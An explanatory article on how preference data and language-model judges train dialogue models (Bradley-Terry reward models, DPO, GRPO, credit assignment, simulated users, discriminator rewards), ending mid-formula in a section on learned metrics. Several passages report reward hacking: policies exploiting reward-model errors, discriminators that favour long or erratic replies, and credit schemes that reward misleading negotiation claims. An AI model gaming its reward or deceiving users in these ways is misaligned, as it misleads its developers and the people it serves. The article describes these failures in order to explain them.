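# Using language-model judgements of dialogue quality as preference data for reinforcement learning from human feedback

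## How preference data trains a dialogue model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give replies that people prefer. Developers use it for chat assistants because almost anyone can say which of two replies is better, even though nobody can write a formula for a good reply. Collecting these comparisons from people takes time and money, so since 2022 developers have used other language models to do much of the comparing. How much harm a mistaken judgement does depends on how training uses it.

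A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, but this alone does not make it an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts Meta's untuned Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the name, then continues with stray facts and fragments of web text. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answers in two sentences. Part of this difference comes from supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on example conversations with good replies.

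Preference data is used after that. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that examples are not enough because qualities such as tone, politeness or safety seldom have one correct reply to imitate, and people find it easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one. OpenAI set the standard recipe with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) how the company had people compare model outputs and used their preferences as the reward signal for fine-tuning GPT-3.

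### From a preference pair to a reward

A preference pair consists of one conversation context, two candidate replies and a label marking the better reply. In an invented example, a tenant tells an assistant that her landlord is keeping her deposit over a scratched floor. The assistant asks how long she lived there. She says four years and asks whether it is even worth arguing. Reply A explains that light scratches after four years often count as ordinary wear, suggests asking the landlord for an itemised bill, and offers to draft the message. Reply B lists eight general facts about tenancy law and then asks again how long she lived there. An annotator labels Reply A as better.

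The stored record contains the conversation so far, both replies and the label. It usually doesn't include a reason for the choice or a measure of how much better the preferred reply is. Some projects do ask annotators how strong their preference is. Meta used these ratings to train Llama 2's reward model, but dropped them for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Annotators may also rank several replies at once. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Those pairs overlap heavily, and mixing them into the data as if they were independent made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI averaged their contributions within each prompt.

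Training needs numbers, and the usual way to get them from choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each reply a hidden reward r and makes the probability that A beats B the logistic function of the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the predicted probability that A wins is 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

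The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as rewards of −2 and −3, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. If a reply to the tenant and a reply to a stranger asking for a soup recipe both score 4, the two replies are not necessarily equally good.

The basic formula also treats all annotators as identical, although they differ in expertise, attention and values. Ignoring those differences can bias the fitted rewards. One fix is to multiply the reward gap between two responses by a reliability factor for each annotator. A less careful annotator might have a factor of one half, so a gap of 1 would give a 62% chance that they prefer the higher-reward response, instead of 73%.

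A reward model is a model that developers fit to preference pairs so that it gives any reply a single number. They typically take a language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a score for the conversation and reply together. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training lowers) is:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores A above B by 1, the loss on the tenant's pair is 0.31. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are tied and 1.31 if B is ahead by 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs, and pairs that the model ranks wrongly have more influence on the adjustment. Developers usually train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting. The loss does not depend on why A won, so if winning replies in the data also tend to be longer or more flattering, the reward model can lower its loss by giving such replies higher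 scores.

### Training the policy

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. The policy receives a conversation and writes a reply, the reward model scores the reply, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens of high-scoring replies more likely and those of low-scoring replies less likely. This cycle repeats many times without the annotator. The tenant's pair affects the policy only through the reward model's scores, most of which are for replies that nobody compared.

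A policy that pursued reward alone could drift into kinds of text where the reward model's scores are wrong, and gain reward without gaining quality (reward hacking). The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Developers estimate it by sampling replies from the policy, computing each reply's log-probability under both the policy and the starting model, and averaging the differences. If the policy gives a reply a log-probability of −40 and the starting model gives it −46, the policy is about 400 times more likely to write it, and the reply adds 6β to the penalty. The penalty is largest when the policy often writes replies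 that the starting model would almost never produce.

The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from the starting model. The objective has an exact solution, in which each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If A and B are the only possible replies, the starting model writes A 20% of the time, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's, then the share of A rises to 40% with β at 1, 65% with β at 0.5, and over 99.9% with β at 0.1. A small β can therefore make the model produce one reply almost every time because of a modest reward gap, which may itself be an error.

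Early large-scale systems mostly approached this solution with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy and trains another network to predict how well an unfinished reply will score. Lambert reports that many recent training runs for reasoning models have removed the KL penalty, partly because a program can check answers in mathematics or coding, which makes the rewards harder to exploit. This argument for dropping the penalty is weaker in dialogue, because no program can check whether the tenant got a good reply.

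Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the exact solution above to give the reward in terms of the policy. The reward of a reply equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the reply to the starting model's, plus a term that is the same for every reply to that conversation and cancels when two replies are compared. Substituting this into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the policy itself, which falls when the ratio for A grows relative to the ratio for B. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed as well as or better than existing methods, including PPO, with almost no hyperparameter tuning. In later comparisons that Lambert reviews, DPO performed slightly worse. One suspected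 cause is that basic DPO learns from stored replies, often written by other models, and gets no feedback on what the policy currently writes.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, is a reinforcement learning method that does not use PPO's additional network. The policy writes several replies to the same conversation, and each receives a score. Subtracting the group's mean from a reply's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the reply's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that reply more or less likely. Scores of 4, 6, 6 and 8 become −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, as do scores of 5.9, 6, 6 and 6.1. When the replies in a group are almost equally good, noise in the scores can therefore change the policy as much as a real difference would.

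### Replacing the human comparison

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure, but a language model makes the preference labels. The term comes from Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, in which a model chose between two replies according to written principles. Liu and colleagues describe the change as replacing a person's probability of preferring A to B with a model's. The Bradley-Terry formula, the loss and the KL penalty do not change. A reward model fitted to these labels estimates which reply the labelling model would choose, and only a comparison with people's choices can show whether people would choose the same one.

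The most obvious advantage of labelling preference data with a language model is its lower cost. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that machine labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. Relabelling a whole dataset after a change in instructions is also faster, because the team does not have to recruit and brief annotators again. Unlike a crowd of annotators, a model can apply one standard throughout.

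That last advantage has a drawback. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisier but less biased than synthetic data. Ten annotators might split seven to three over the tenant's replies, and if the split comes from careless reading, more labels will average it out. But a model that tends to choose long lists will choose B here and in similar conversations, so more labels from that model only reinforce the mistake in the reward model. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that biases can pass from the labelling model into the preferences, and that the trained policy may amplify them.

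### Where a model's judgement can enter

A judge is a language model that a developer asks to compare or score replies or conversations. Its best-known use is labelling pairs. The judge reads the tenant's conversation with both replies and picks one, and the result goes into a dataset that trains a reward model or, through DPO, the policy. Because the labelling is finished before reinforcement learning begins, Lee and colleagues consider even a very large judge potentially affordable here. They also describe fitting a reward model to these labels as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. The reward model can add errors that were not in the judge's labels.

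Judges can also filter data. People may supply the labels while a judge, or a classifier trained to score dialogue, removes incoherent conversations and suspicious labels. Or a judge may label most comparisons and leave the difficult ones to people. Lambert finds that later work with broader tests supports this division of labour. A filter can influence the policy even if it never ranks two replies. If it discards every conversation in which the better reply was short, the reward model will be trained on few examples where a short reply was preferred.

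A judge or reward model can also rank N replies that the policy writes to the same conversation. In rejection sampling, developers fine-tune the policy on the top-ranked replies, using the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning. In best-of-N sampling, the user sees the top-ranked reply and the policy's weights don't change. A larger N makes the batch more likely to contain an excellent reply, but also more likely to contain one that the judge or reward model badly overrates.

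Lambert compares two rules for selecting replies to train on, using an example with five prompts and four replies to each. Keeping the best reply to each prompt gives one training example per prompt, while keeping the five highest-scoring replies overall gives two for one prompt and none for another. The overall rule is hard to justify with a Bradley-Terry reward model, because pairwise labels do not set a common level for scores across conversations. A prompt may be left out only because all its scores happen to be low.

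A judge's score can also be used directly as the reward. In what Lee and colleagues call direct-RLAIF, the judge rates each new reply from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to both 7 and 8, the average before rescaling is 7.5. Newer systems often give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria to check one by one, and derive the reward from the results.

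This arrangement needs no preference labels and no reward model. A reward model typically learns from replies generated by the starting policy, and its scores become less dependable as the policy's replies change, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness. A general-purpose judge avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on those early replies. But the judge has to run on every reply the policy generates in training, so its size has a greater effect on the cost.

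Direct scoring creates no stored preference data, but it shares the weaknesses of machine-made labels. If the judge overrates long lists, a reward model trained on its labels learns to overrate them too, and a policy trained directly on its scores is rewarded for them at every update. Researchers can check stored labels before training starts by labelling a few hundred of the pairs by hand and counting the disagreements. They have to check direct scores during training, because the policy generates the scored replies only then.

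## What makes a conversation good, and how credit reaches each reply

The annotator who chose Reply A for the tenant may have found it more useful, easier to read, or kinder than Reply B, but the label records only the choice. A language model that labels thousands of such pairs needs instructions about what to look for, because "quality" covers several properties that can conflict.

### Properties that people call quality

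A coherent reply fits the conversation so far and does not contradict it. "That sounds stressful" is a coherent reply to the tenant, but it would also suit almost anyone with a problem, so it lacks specificity. The suggestion to ask for an itemised bill is specific to her case. An interesting reply makes the user want to continue. Google scored its LaMDA chatbot on three similar properties. A helpful reply brings the user closer to their goal, and a harmless one does not hurt them or anyone else. Refusing to discuss legal matters would be harmless but would not help the tenant.

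Task success depends on what happens outside the chat, such as whether the tenant gets her deposit back. Satisfaction is the tenant's own judgement, which she may form long before she hears from the landlord.

Projects that need a single score have to combine such properties. For *DiQAD*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023) collected about 100,000 Chinese dialogues in which members of the public put questions to human experts online. Hired annotators considered grammar, relevance, consistency, empathy, proactivity and informativeness, then gave the whole dialogue a score of 0, 1 or 2. None of the six definitions covers whether the information is true. A dialogue that fails on any of the first four properties gets 0. One that passes those but offers little information or initiative gets 1, and a 2 requires all six. An informative dialogue with bad grammar therefore scores lower than an uninformative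 one that passes the first four. The scale has only three points because annotators agreed less when they used five.

### Who gives the verdict

The user knows what they wanted and how much effort it took to get it, but often can't tell whether the answer was correct. An outside annotator can compare many transcripts by the same standard but has to guess what the user wanted. A domain expert can catch errors that both would miss but, like the annotator, sees only the text.

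These verdicts can differ even on whether a task succeeded. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline and shop customers. The benchmark normally uses a language model as the customer and passes the agent if the final database matches the expected one. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Neither measure is fully reliable, because participants could not inspect the database, the check rejects valid solutions that its designers did not foresee, and later audits found faulty tasks in this version of the benchmark.

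The choice of rater matters most when a reply's manner and substance differ in quality. Suppose an assistant tells the tenant, with great sympathy, that landlords can never charge for floors. She and an annotator who knows no housing law may both rate the chat highly, but a housing lawyer would not. The same thing can happen in mental health. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years.

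A curt but correct answer is harder to rate. Zhao and colleagues count the bare date as a satisfactory answer to when the basketball player Yao Ming retired, and the date with an account of his farewell press conference as a better one. Someone settling a bet would probably prefer the bare date, but a person in distress might need more than the facts. Another psychiatrist told Jafari and colleagues that a safe reply can be so cold that the person closes the chat and does not try again.

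Users sometimes give up without complaining. After six replies that miss her point, a tenant writes "OK, thanks anyway" and leaves. The transcript is long, coherent and courteous, so it would score highly on a measure that rewards length or politeness. A short survey after the chat would probably reveal the failure. Without one, an annotator has to check whether her original question was answered.

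### When experts disagree

Jafari and colleagues tested whether experts can settle what a good reply is in a specialised field, using three certified psychiatrists as raters. The team wrote 90 prompts from imaginary users, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each prompt, giving 360 replies. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, the psychiatrists separately rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The factors included the severity of potential harm, correctness, empathy, and boundaries (how clearly the reply states an AI's limits).

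The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between replies rather than from differences between raters or error. A common guideline treats values under 0.40 as poor. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and was 0.269 with all factors pooled. For the average of the three raters, it ranged from 0.223 to 0.556. The psychiatrists differed most over replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least over replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

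Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A scored 4. According to the interviews, this was because C gave high marks only when a reply explicitly said that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A was content if the reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. More broadly, A looked first for danger, B asked whether the reply would lead someone to seek help, and C stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate clinical philosophies, which more calibration would not reconcile.

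That conclusion rests on three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Each rated every reply once, so the study didn't measure how consistent each one was over repeated ratings. It also collected scores rather than comparisons, and its ICC counts a constant gap between raters as disagreement. A rater who always scores one point lower than a colleague would still choose the same reply from any pair, so preference labels from these psychiatrists might agree more than their scores did. They probably wouldn't agree fully, because the three also related the factors differently. Empathy and boundary scores were strongly correlated for psychiatrist B (0.90) and almost unrelated for C (0.05).

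A reward model doesn't show whether raters disagreed with each other or were each undecided. Suppose two out of three psychiatrists prefer one reply. The Bradley-Terry model fits their choices with a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. It would fit the same gap if all three were undecided and each chose that reply two times in three. The measured "human preference" also depends on who is on the panel. Adding a fourth psychiatrist who sides with the majority raises the gap to 1.10, and adding one who sides with the minority reduces it to zero.

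Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical approach before rating, and that developers keep the ratings from each approach separate. A crisis line could then give more weight to ratings from experts whose approach suits its callers. Developers of a general-purpose assistant can't choose weights this way, because its next user may be idly curious or in danger.

### Good replies and good conversations

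Most preference data concerns single replies, but choosing the best-looking reply at each turn may not produce the best conversation. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies complete code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. The other first asks what the user wants. A model judging helpfulness preferred the complete code. A test of correctness gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the researchers simulated the next two or three exchanges and scored the results, the question scored much higher, because the answers to it led to the right code.

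A human rater who sees only the two replies faces the same difficulty. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that nobody can judge whether an assistant should answer or ask for details until they see what the user says next and how the assistant uses it. Tests with pre-written user messages don't solve this, because the messages stay the same whatever the assistant writes. *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises such tests for producing shallow, unnatural conversations.

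Clarifying questions don't always improve a conversation. Reply B, for example, asked the tenant something she had already answered. The model that Wu and colleagues trained to look ahead asked a question in 52.8% of cases that a separate benchmark labelled ambiguous, compared with 16.3% for the original model. But it also asked more unnecessary questions, answering 72.3% of the clear cases directly, compared with 90.4% for the original.

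### Dividing the credit

If the goal is a good conversation, it is natural to score the conversation as a whole. But training adjusts the probability of each reply, so the training method has to turn that one score into a signal for every reply. This is known in reinforcement learning as the credit assignment problem.

In a longer version of the tenant's chat, the assistant gives four replies. The first explains ordinary wear. The second wrongly assumes that the tenant has lived in the flat for four months, and she replies that it has been four years. The third gives the right advice, and the fourth drafts a good letter to the landlord. A judge scores the conversation 8 out of 10. The simplest method gives all four replies a reward of 8.

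Suppose training uses GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, and three other conversations from the same opening score 6, 5 and 5. The four scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.22, so every reply in the tenant's conversation has an advantage of +1.63. The update uses this same advantage to make both the mistaken reply and the letter more likely.

This can correct itself over many conversations, because those with the mistake should score lower on average than those without it. If the mistake lowers the score by one point on average, and scores vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 2, a developer needs about 32 conversations of each kind before the difference is twice its standard error. Real conversations also differ in many such ways at once, and the same mistake seldom recurs in the same words.

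### Attributing the score after the conversation

One remedy is to have a judge read the finished conversation and decide how much each reply contributed. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, did this in SOTOPIA, an environment where two characters with private goals talk to each other, for example to negotiate a price. GPT-4o scores how far a character achieved its goal, G. It then gives each of that character's utterances an attribution between 0 and 1:

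reward for a reply = G × attribution

With attributions of 0.8, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the tenant's four replies would receive 6.4, 0.8, 5.6 and 7.2 in place of four 8s. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these values from the conversation up to that point, since the rest does not yet exist when the policy writes a reply. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the predictions. They compared several ways of assigning the score on the 14 hardest scenarios, with GPT-4o rating goal completion out of 10:

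| How replies receive credit | Goal score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning (imitation of GPT-4o only) | 6.76 |
| Every reply gets the full score | 5.61 |
| One selected reply gets the full score | 6.64 |
| The score is split, with shares adding up to 1 | 6.74 |
| Each reply gets its own attribution | 7.21 |
| Own attribution, averaged over three qualities | 7.81 |

Giving every reply the full score made the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. In the best version, GPT-4o gave replies credit for maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge as well as for advancing the goal. When GPT-4o had to assign the values from the preceding dialogue alone, without seeing what followed, the result fell from 7.81 to 6.69.

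Human ratings improved less than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's rating rose from 6.84 with an earlier method to 7.81 with the full version of Sotopia-RL, while the human rating rose from 5.41 to 5.89. Adding the two extra qualities raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.60 points and the human rating by only 0.09. Yu and colleagues argue that the gains aren't reward hacking because they persist with five different evaluators and five different conversation partners. But the size of the gain varies a good deal. It was about 1 point against a copy of the imitation-trained model and 0.17 against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

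A developer could apply attribution to logs of real chats, since it does not need a simulated user. In Sotopia-RL, however, models played both characters, so the method assumes that an utterance that works on a model would also work on a person. It also assumes that the judge can identify causes from a single transcript. Different language models assigned similar credit, with correlations above 0.7, but they could all make the same mistakes about what moved the conversation forward. Giving credit for achieving a goal can also reward dishonesty, since, as Yu and colleagues note, a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal.

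### Simulating what follows

CollabLLM estimates a reply's effect by trying out its consequences. The policy writes a candidate reply, a language model playing the user responds, and the two continue for a set number of exchanges. Repeating this gives several possible futures for the same reply. The reward is the average score of the resulting conversations, where:

score = task result − length penalty + interactivity

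The task result might be the accuracy of a final answer. The penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a maximum of 1, so a conversation gains nothing from length alone. A judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

In the tenant's case, a developer would return to the point just before the mistake and try both the mistaken reply and an alternative. If three continuations of the mistaken reply score 8, 6 and 5, its reward is their average, 6.3, even though the original conversation happened to score 8. If the alternative's continuations score 9, 8 and 8, its reward is 8.3. The two replies then form an ordinary preference pair. Wu and colleagues use such pairs for DPO, but can also use the rewards directly in reinforcement learning.

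They trained Llama 3.1 8B for document writing, coding and mathematics, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. In tests on documents, looking one to three exchanges ahead gave better results than rewarding only the immediate reply, and they chose two to balance performance against computation. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 11.0% to 16.5%, while telling the original model to ask more questions raised it only to 12.5%. The judge's interactivity rating for document writing doubled from 46 to 92 out of 100, but this is weaker evidence because the training reward also included interactivity.

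The better evidence is a study in which 201 people each wrote a document with one of the assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Some participants still complained that it asked for information they had already given.

In the document task, the simulated user's prompt contains a complete article, described as what the user would consider satisfactory, and instructions to begin with vague requests, put in little effort and make occasional mistakes. The method therefore assumes an unusual user, who has a settled goal, holds back the details and can supply them when asked, which makes clarifying questions reliably useful. The tenant, who asks whether it is even worth arguing, has no settled goal. Participants in the human study started with only a rough idea of their document, so the benefit did not depend entirely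 on that assumption.

### Comparing whole conversations

An earlier method by Shani and colleagues compares two complete conversations that began from the same point, rather than scoring replies. A preference model learns to predict which one a rater would choose. During training, a second network estimates how likely an unfinished conversation is to win such a comparison. If the estimate for the tenant's conversation falls from 60% before the mistaken reply to 40% after it, the drop counts against that reply, even if the assistant later recovers and the conversation wins.

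Their main experiment trained a model to teach a topic to a student with particular learning habits. Gemini Ultra, a Google model, wrote the initial conversations and chose the better of two lessons. A smaller model fine-tuned on those conversations played the student. No person took part, and the researchers say their target was Gemini's preferences.

Ordinary RLHF on whole conversations beat RLHF on single replies in 82% of comparisons when the teacher had 3 billion parameters, but in only 55% when it had 770 million. The team's strongest algorithm did not use a Bradley-Terry reward. It trained the policy to beat lessons generated by a blend of itself and the starting model. This algorithm beat whole-conversation RLHF in 86% of comparisons with the larger teacher and 71% with the smaller one.

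One baseline, which resembles CollabLLM, took two possible replies, continued the lesson from each, and labelled the pair by which finished lesson was better. A policy trained on these labels did no better than one trained on direct ratings of single replies, winning 48.5% of comparisons, and it lost 59% of the time to RLHF on whole conversations. Shani and colleagues suggest that such estimates become outdated as the policy changes, because they describe how the old policy would have continued. The online versions of CollabLLM avoid this by running new simulations with the current policy.

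Human raters could compare whole conversations from real chats, since they wouldn't have to judge individual replies. But the policy still needs a conversation partner during reinforcement learning, because it produces new conversations throughout training. If that partner is a simulated student, it has to respond to lessons unlike those it was trained on.

### Credit from the user's reactions

Several methods from 2026 score each reply by how the user's state changes after it. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains models for emotional support, using a judge that tracks how far a simulated user is from having their needs met. The immediate reward for a reply is the reduction in that distance. If a reply takes it from 10 to 8, the reward is +2, and if the next reply takes it back up to 9, the reward is −1. *MICA* combines this with a second signal that adds up later rewards, so a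 reply can also earn credit for progress that appears several turns afterwards.

MICA raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on EMPA, an emotional-support benchmark, from 68.9 to 84.2. Whole-conversation scoring with GRPO reached 73.6. But the researchers built their training environment from EMPA, and accuracy on EmoBench, a separate test of emotional understanding, rose only from 56.5% to 58.2%. *EIBench* (2026) similarly rewards replies that leave the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage.

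*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) treats the user's next message as evidence about the preceding reply, alongside a reward for the final result. The tenant's correction would count against the mistaken reply without extra simulation. This works only when the user notices the error and objects. It also rewards the policy for eliciting pleasant reactions, and the paper cites earlier work in which a model trained on real users' reactions learned to reward hack.

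### How closely simulated users resemble people

All of these experiments trained their models against simulated users, so the credit a reply receives is only as good as the simulated reaction to it. In their τ-bench study, Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with people on the same tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, and when the agent made an error they often tried another approach without complaining. With GPT-4o as the customer, 49% of messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29% for people.

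A simulated user who is always patient and polite hides the harm a mistake does. If the simulated tenant calmly restates her four years whenever the assistant gets them wrong, the conversation still ends well and the mistaken reply keeps most of its reward, whereas a real tenant might leave. Constant politeness also makes it harder to detect in training when a user has given up and is politely ending the conversation.

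Zhou and colleagues found that models with greater general ability were not reliably better at simulating customers faithfully. Four models fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation did not close the gap with real customers either. In a small trial, they rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

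Simulated users' errors vary in direction, so a developer cannot correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones. They were least accurate at representing speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A policy trained on simulated reactions may therefore learn from users that poorly represent some of the people it will serve.

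## Classifiers trained to score dialogue

Before general-purpose language models could judge dialogue from written instructions, researchers trained classifiers, also called discriminators, on labelled examples to score dialogue quality. A classifier learns only the distinction that its labels encode, so the approach developed largely through changes in what researchers chose to label.

### Human or machine

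The easiest label to collect is whether a person or a machine wrote the reply. Nobody has to rate anything, because the human examples can come from any collection of human conversations and the rest from the dialogue model. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) used this label as the basis for a reward in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*. They borrowed the design from image generation, where one network produces pictures and another learns to tell them from real ones.

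Their generator was a small network that had learned from film and television subtitles to write the next line. The discriminator read the conversation with a reply and gave the probability that a person had written the reply. That probability was the generator's reward. Training repeated this loop:

1. Take a real exchange, have the generator write its own reply to the same context, and update the discriminator to separate the two replies. Do this five times.
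2. Have the generator write another reply and score it with the discriminator. Make the reply more likely if its score is above the expected level, and less likely if it is below.
3. Also train the generator on the human reply, as in ordinary next-token training.

Without the last step, training collapsed within hours. Whenever the generator produced poor replies for a while, the discriminator classified them all as machine-generated and gave them low rewards. Those rewards indicated that the replies were bad, but not what a good one would look like, and the generator had almost no chance of finding one at random.

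The credit assignment problem also arises within a single reply. If the generator answers "I don't know" when asked its name, one low score makes all three words less likely, although "I" could have begun a good answer. In the better version of their method, Li and colleagues scored each partial reply by completing it five times and averaging the discriminator's scores. CollabLLM later used a similar method for whole exchanges.

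Human judges compared the trained model with a 2016 system on 200 items. The new model won 62% of the single-reply comparisons and lost 18%, with the rest tied. On simulated three-turn conversations it won 72% and lost 10%. The reward had therefore led to replies that people preferred to those of the earlier system.

A second test showed how unreliable the label can be. Li and colleagues trained a separate evaluator to detect machine-written dialogue and counted how often it classified each model's output as human. The rate was 9.8% for their best adversarial model and 3.7% for a conventionally trained model that searched for its most probable reply. When the conventional model chose its words by random sampling instead, the rate rose to 37.2%, although some of the replies were incoherent, irrelevant or ungrammatical. A policy could therefore earn reward from such an evaluator by producing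 erratic replies.

Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, found similar quirks in a discriminator for Smart Reply, Google's feature that suggests short answers to emails. It distinguished human from generated replies 62.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But it favoured long replies even when they made no sense, and among replies of equal length it ranked "Ya" above "Yes" because the generator seldom wrote "Ya". They had no evidence that people would prefer a model that fooled the discriminator more often.

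Even a perfect discriminator would not measure preference. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, give the formula for an ideal one that sees equal amounts of human and machine text. They apply it to single tokens, but it holds for whole replies too:

D = P(human) / (P(human) + P(model))

Here P(human) is how often people write the reply in that context, and P(model) is how often the model does. Suppose people answer a question with "I don't know" 3% of the time and the model does so 9% of the time. D is then 0.25, and training makes the reply rarer. Once the model also writes it 3% of the time, D is 0.5, as it is for any reply the model writes as often as people do. Training therefore doesn't discourage dull replies unless the model writes them more often than people do.

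The formula also penalizes unusually good replies. If one person in a thousand would give the tenant a patient and accurate account of ordinary wear, and the model gives it four times in a thousand, D is 0.2 and training discourages it. Besides using the discriminator, Li and colleagues tried to prevent dullness by removing very short replies from the training data and reducing the influence of replies made up of common words.

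Askell and colleagues trained discriminators of this kind and used them to rank 100 samples for each prompt, but the language model's probabilities gave a better ranking. Multiplying those probabilities by D / (1 − D) improved on the language model's ranking, as the formula predicts, because that ratio equals P(human) / P(model). But the product is only an estimate of how often people would write the text.

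### Better or worse

Comparisons between replies address quality more directly. Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, asked when learning from comparisons beats imitating good examples. They studied binary discrimination, where an item is right or wrong, such as code that passes or fails its tests. They also studied ranked preference modelling, where items lie on a scale and each pair shows which is higher. For both, they trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters with the same pairwise loss that is used for reward models.

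The ranked tasks involved choosing the better summary, the more pleasant scenario and the most plausible continuation of an event. Preference models were much more accurate than imitation learning on these tasks, and their lead tended to grow with model size. The two methods performed about equally well at every size on six binary tasks, including code correctness and several kinds of moral judgement.

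Imitation uses ranked data poorly because a developer must either discard all but the best examples or teach the model to copy mediocre ones. A preference model also learns from the worse examples. Most dialogue data is ranked. Both replies to the tenant in the opening example might pass as acceptable, so a comparison would separate them but a binary label would not. The result also matters for reinforcement learning, since a policy is unlikely to learn behaviour that its reward model cannot recognise.

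However, none of the nine datasets consisted of chats, and classifying a task as binary or graded took some judgement. For example, code either passes its tests or fails, but its quality is a matter of degree. The result for binary tasks may also depend on the amount of training data. Askell and colleagues cite a study of mathematics problems in which a right-or-wrong classifier did outperform imitation, with thousands of times less training data than their code experiment.

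Binary labels were more useful at an earlier stage of training. Askell and colleagues trained their models on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before fine-tuning them on a small preference dataset. Converting these pairs into separate "good" and "bad" examples raised later accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the final dataset had 500 pairs, and by 2 points when it had 5,000. They suggest that a model that has learned Reddit's detailed ranking has to unlearn parts of it when the next task ranks things differently. An experiment with arbitrary symbols in scrambled orders supported this explanation.

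### Rated qualities

Early learned metrics tried to predict ratings of a named quality, which, unlike preference labels, record what the rater was judging. For *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) collected human ratings of appropriateness, from 1 to 5, for 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations. They wanted to replace metrics such as BLEU, which counts the words a reply shares with a reference reply written by a person. If someone suggests a film, it is sensible to propose something active instead, but that reply may share no words with a reference reply that accepts.

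Their model, ADEM, converts the context, the reference and the candidate reply into vectors c, r and x, and computes:

score = (cᵀMx + rᵀNx − α) / β

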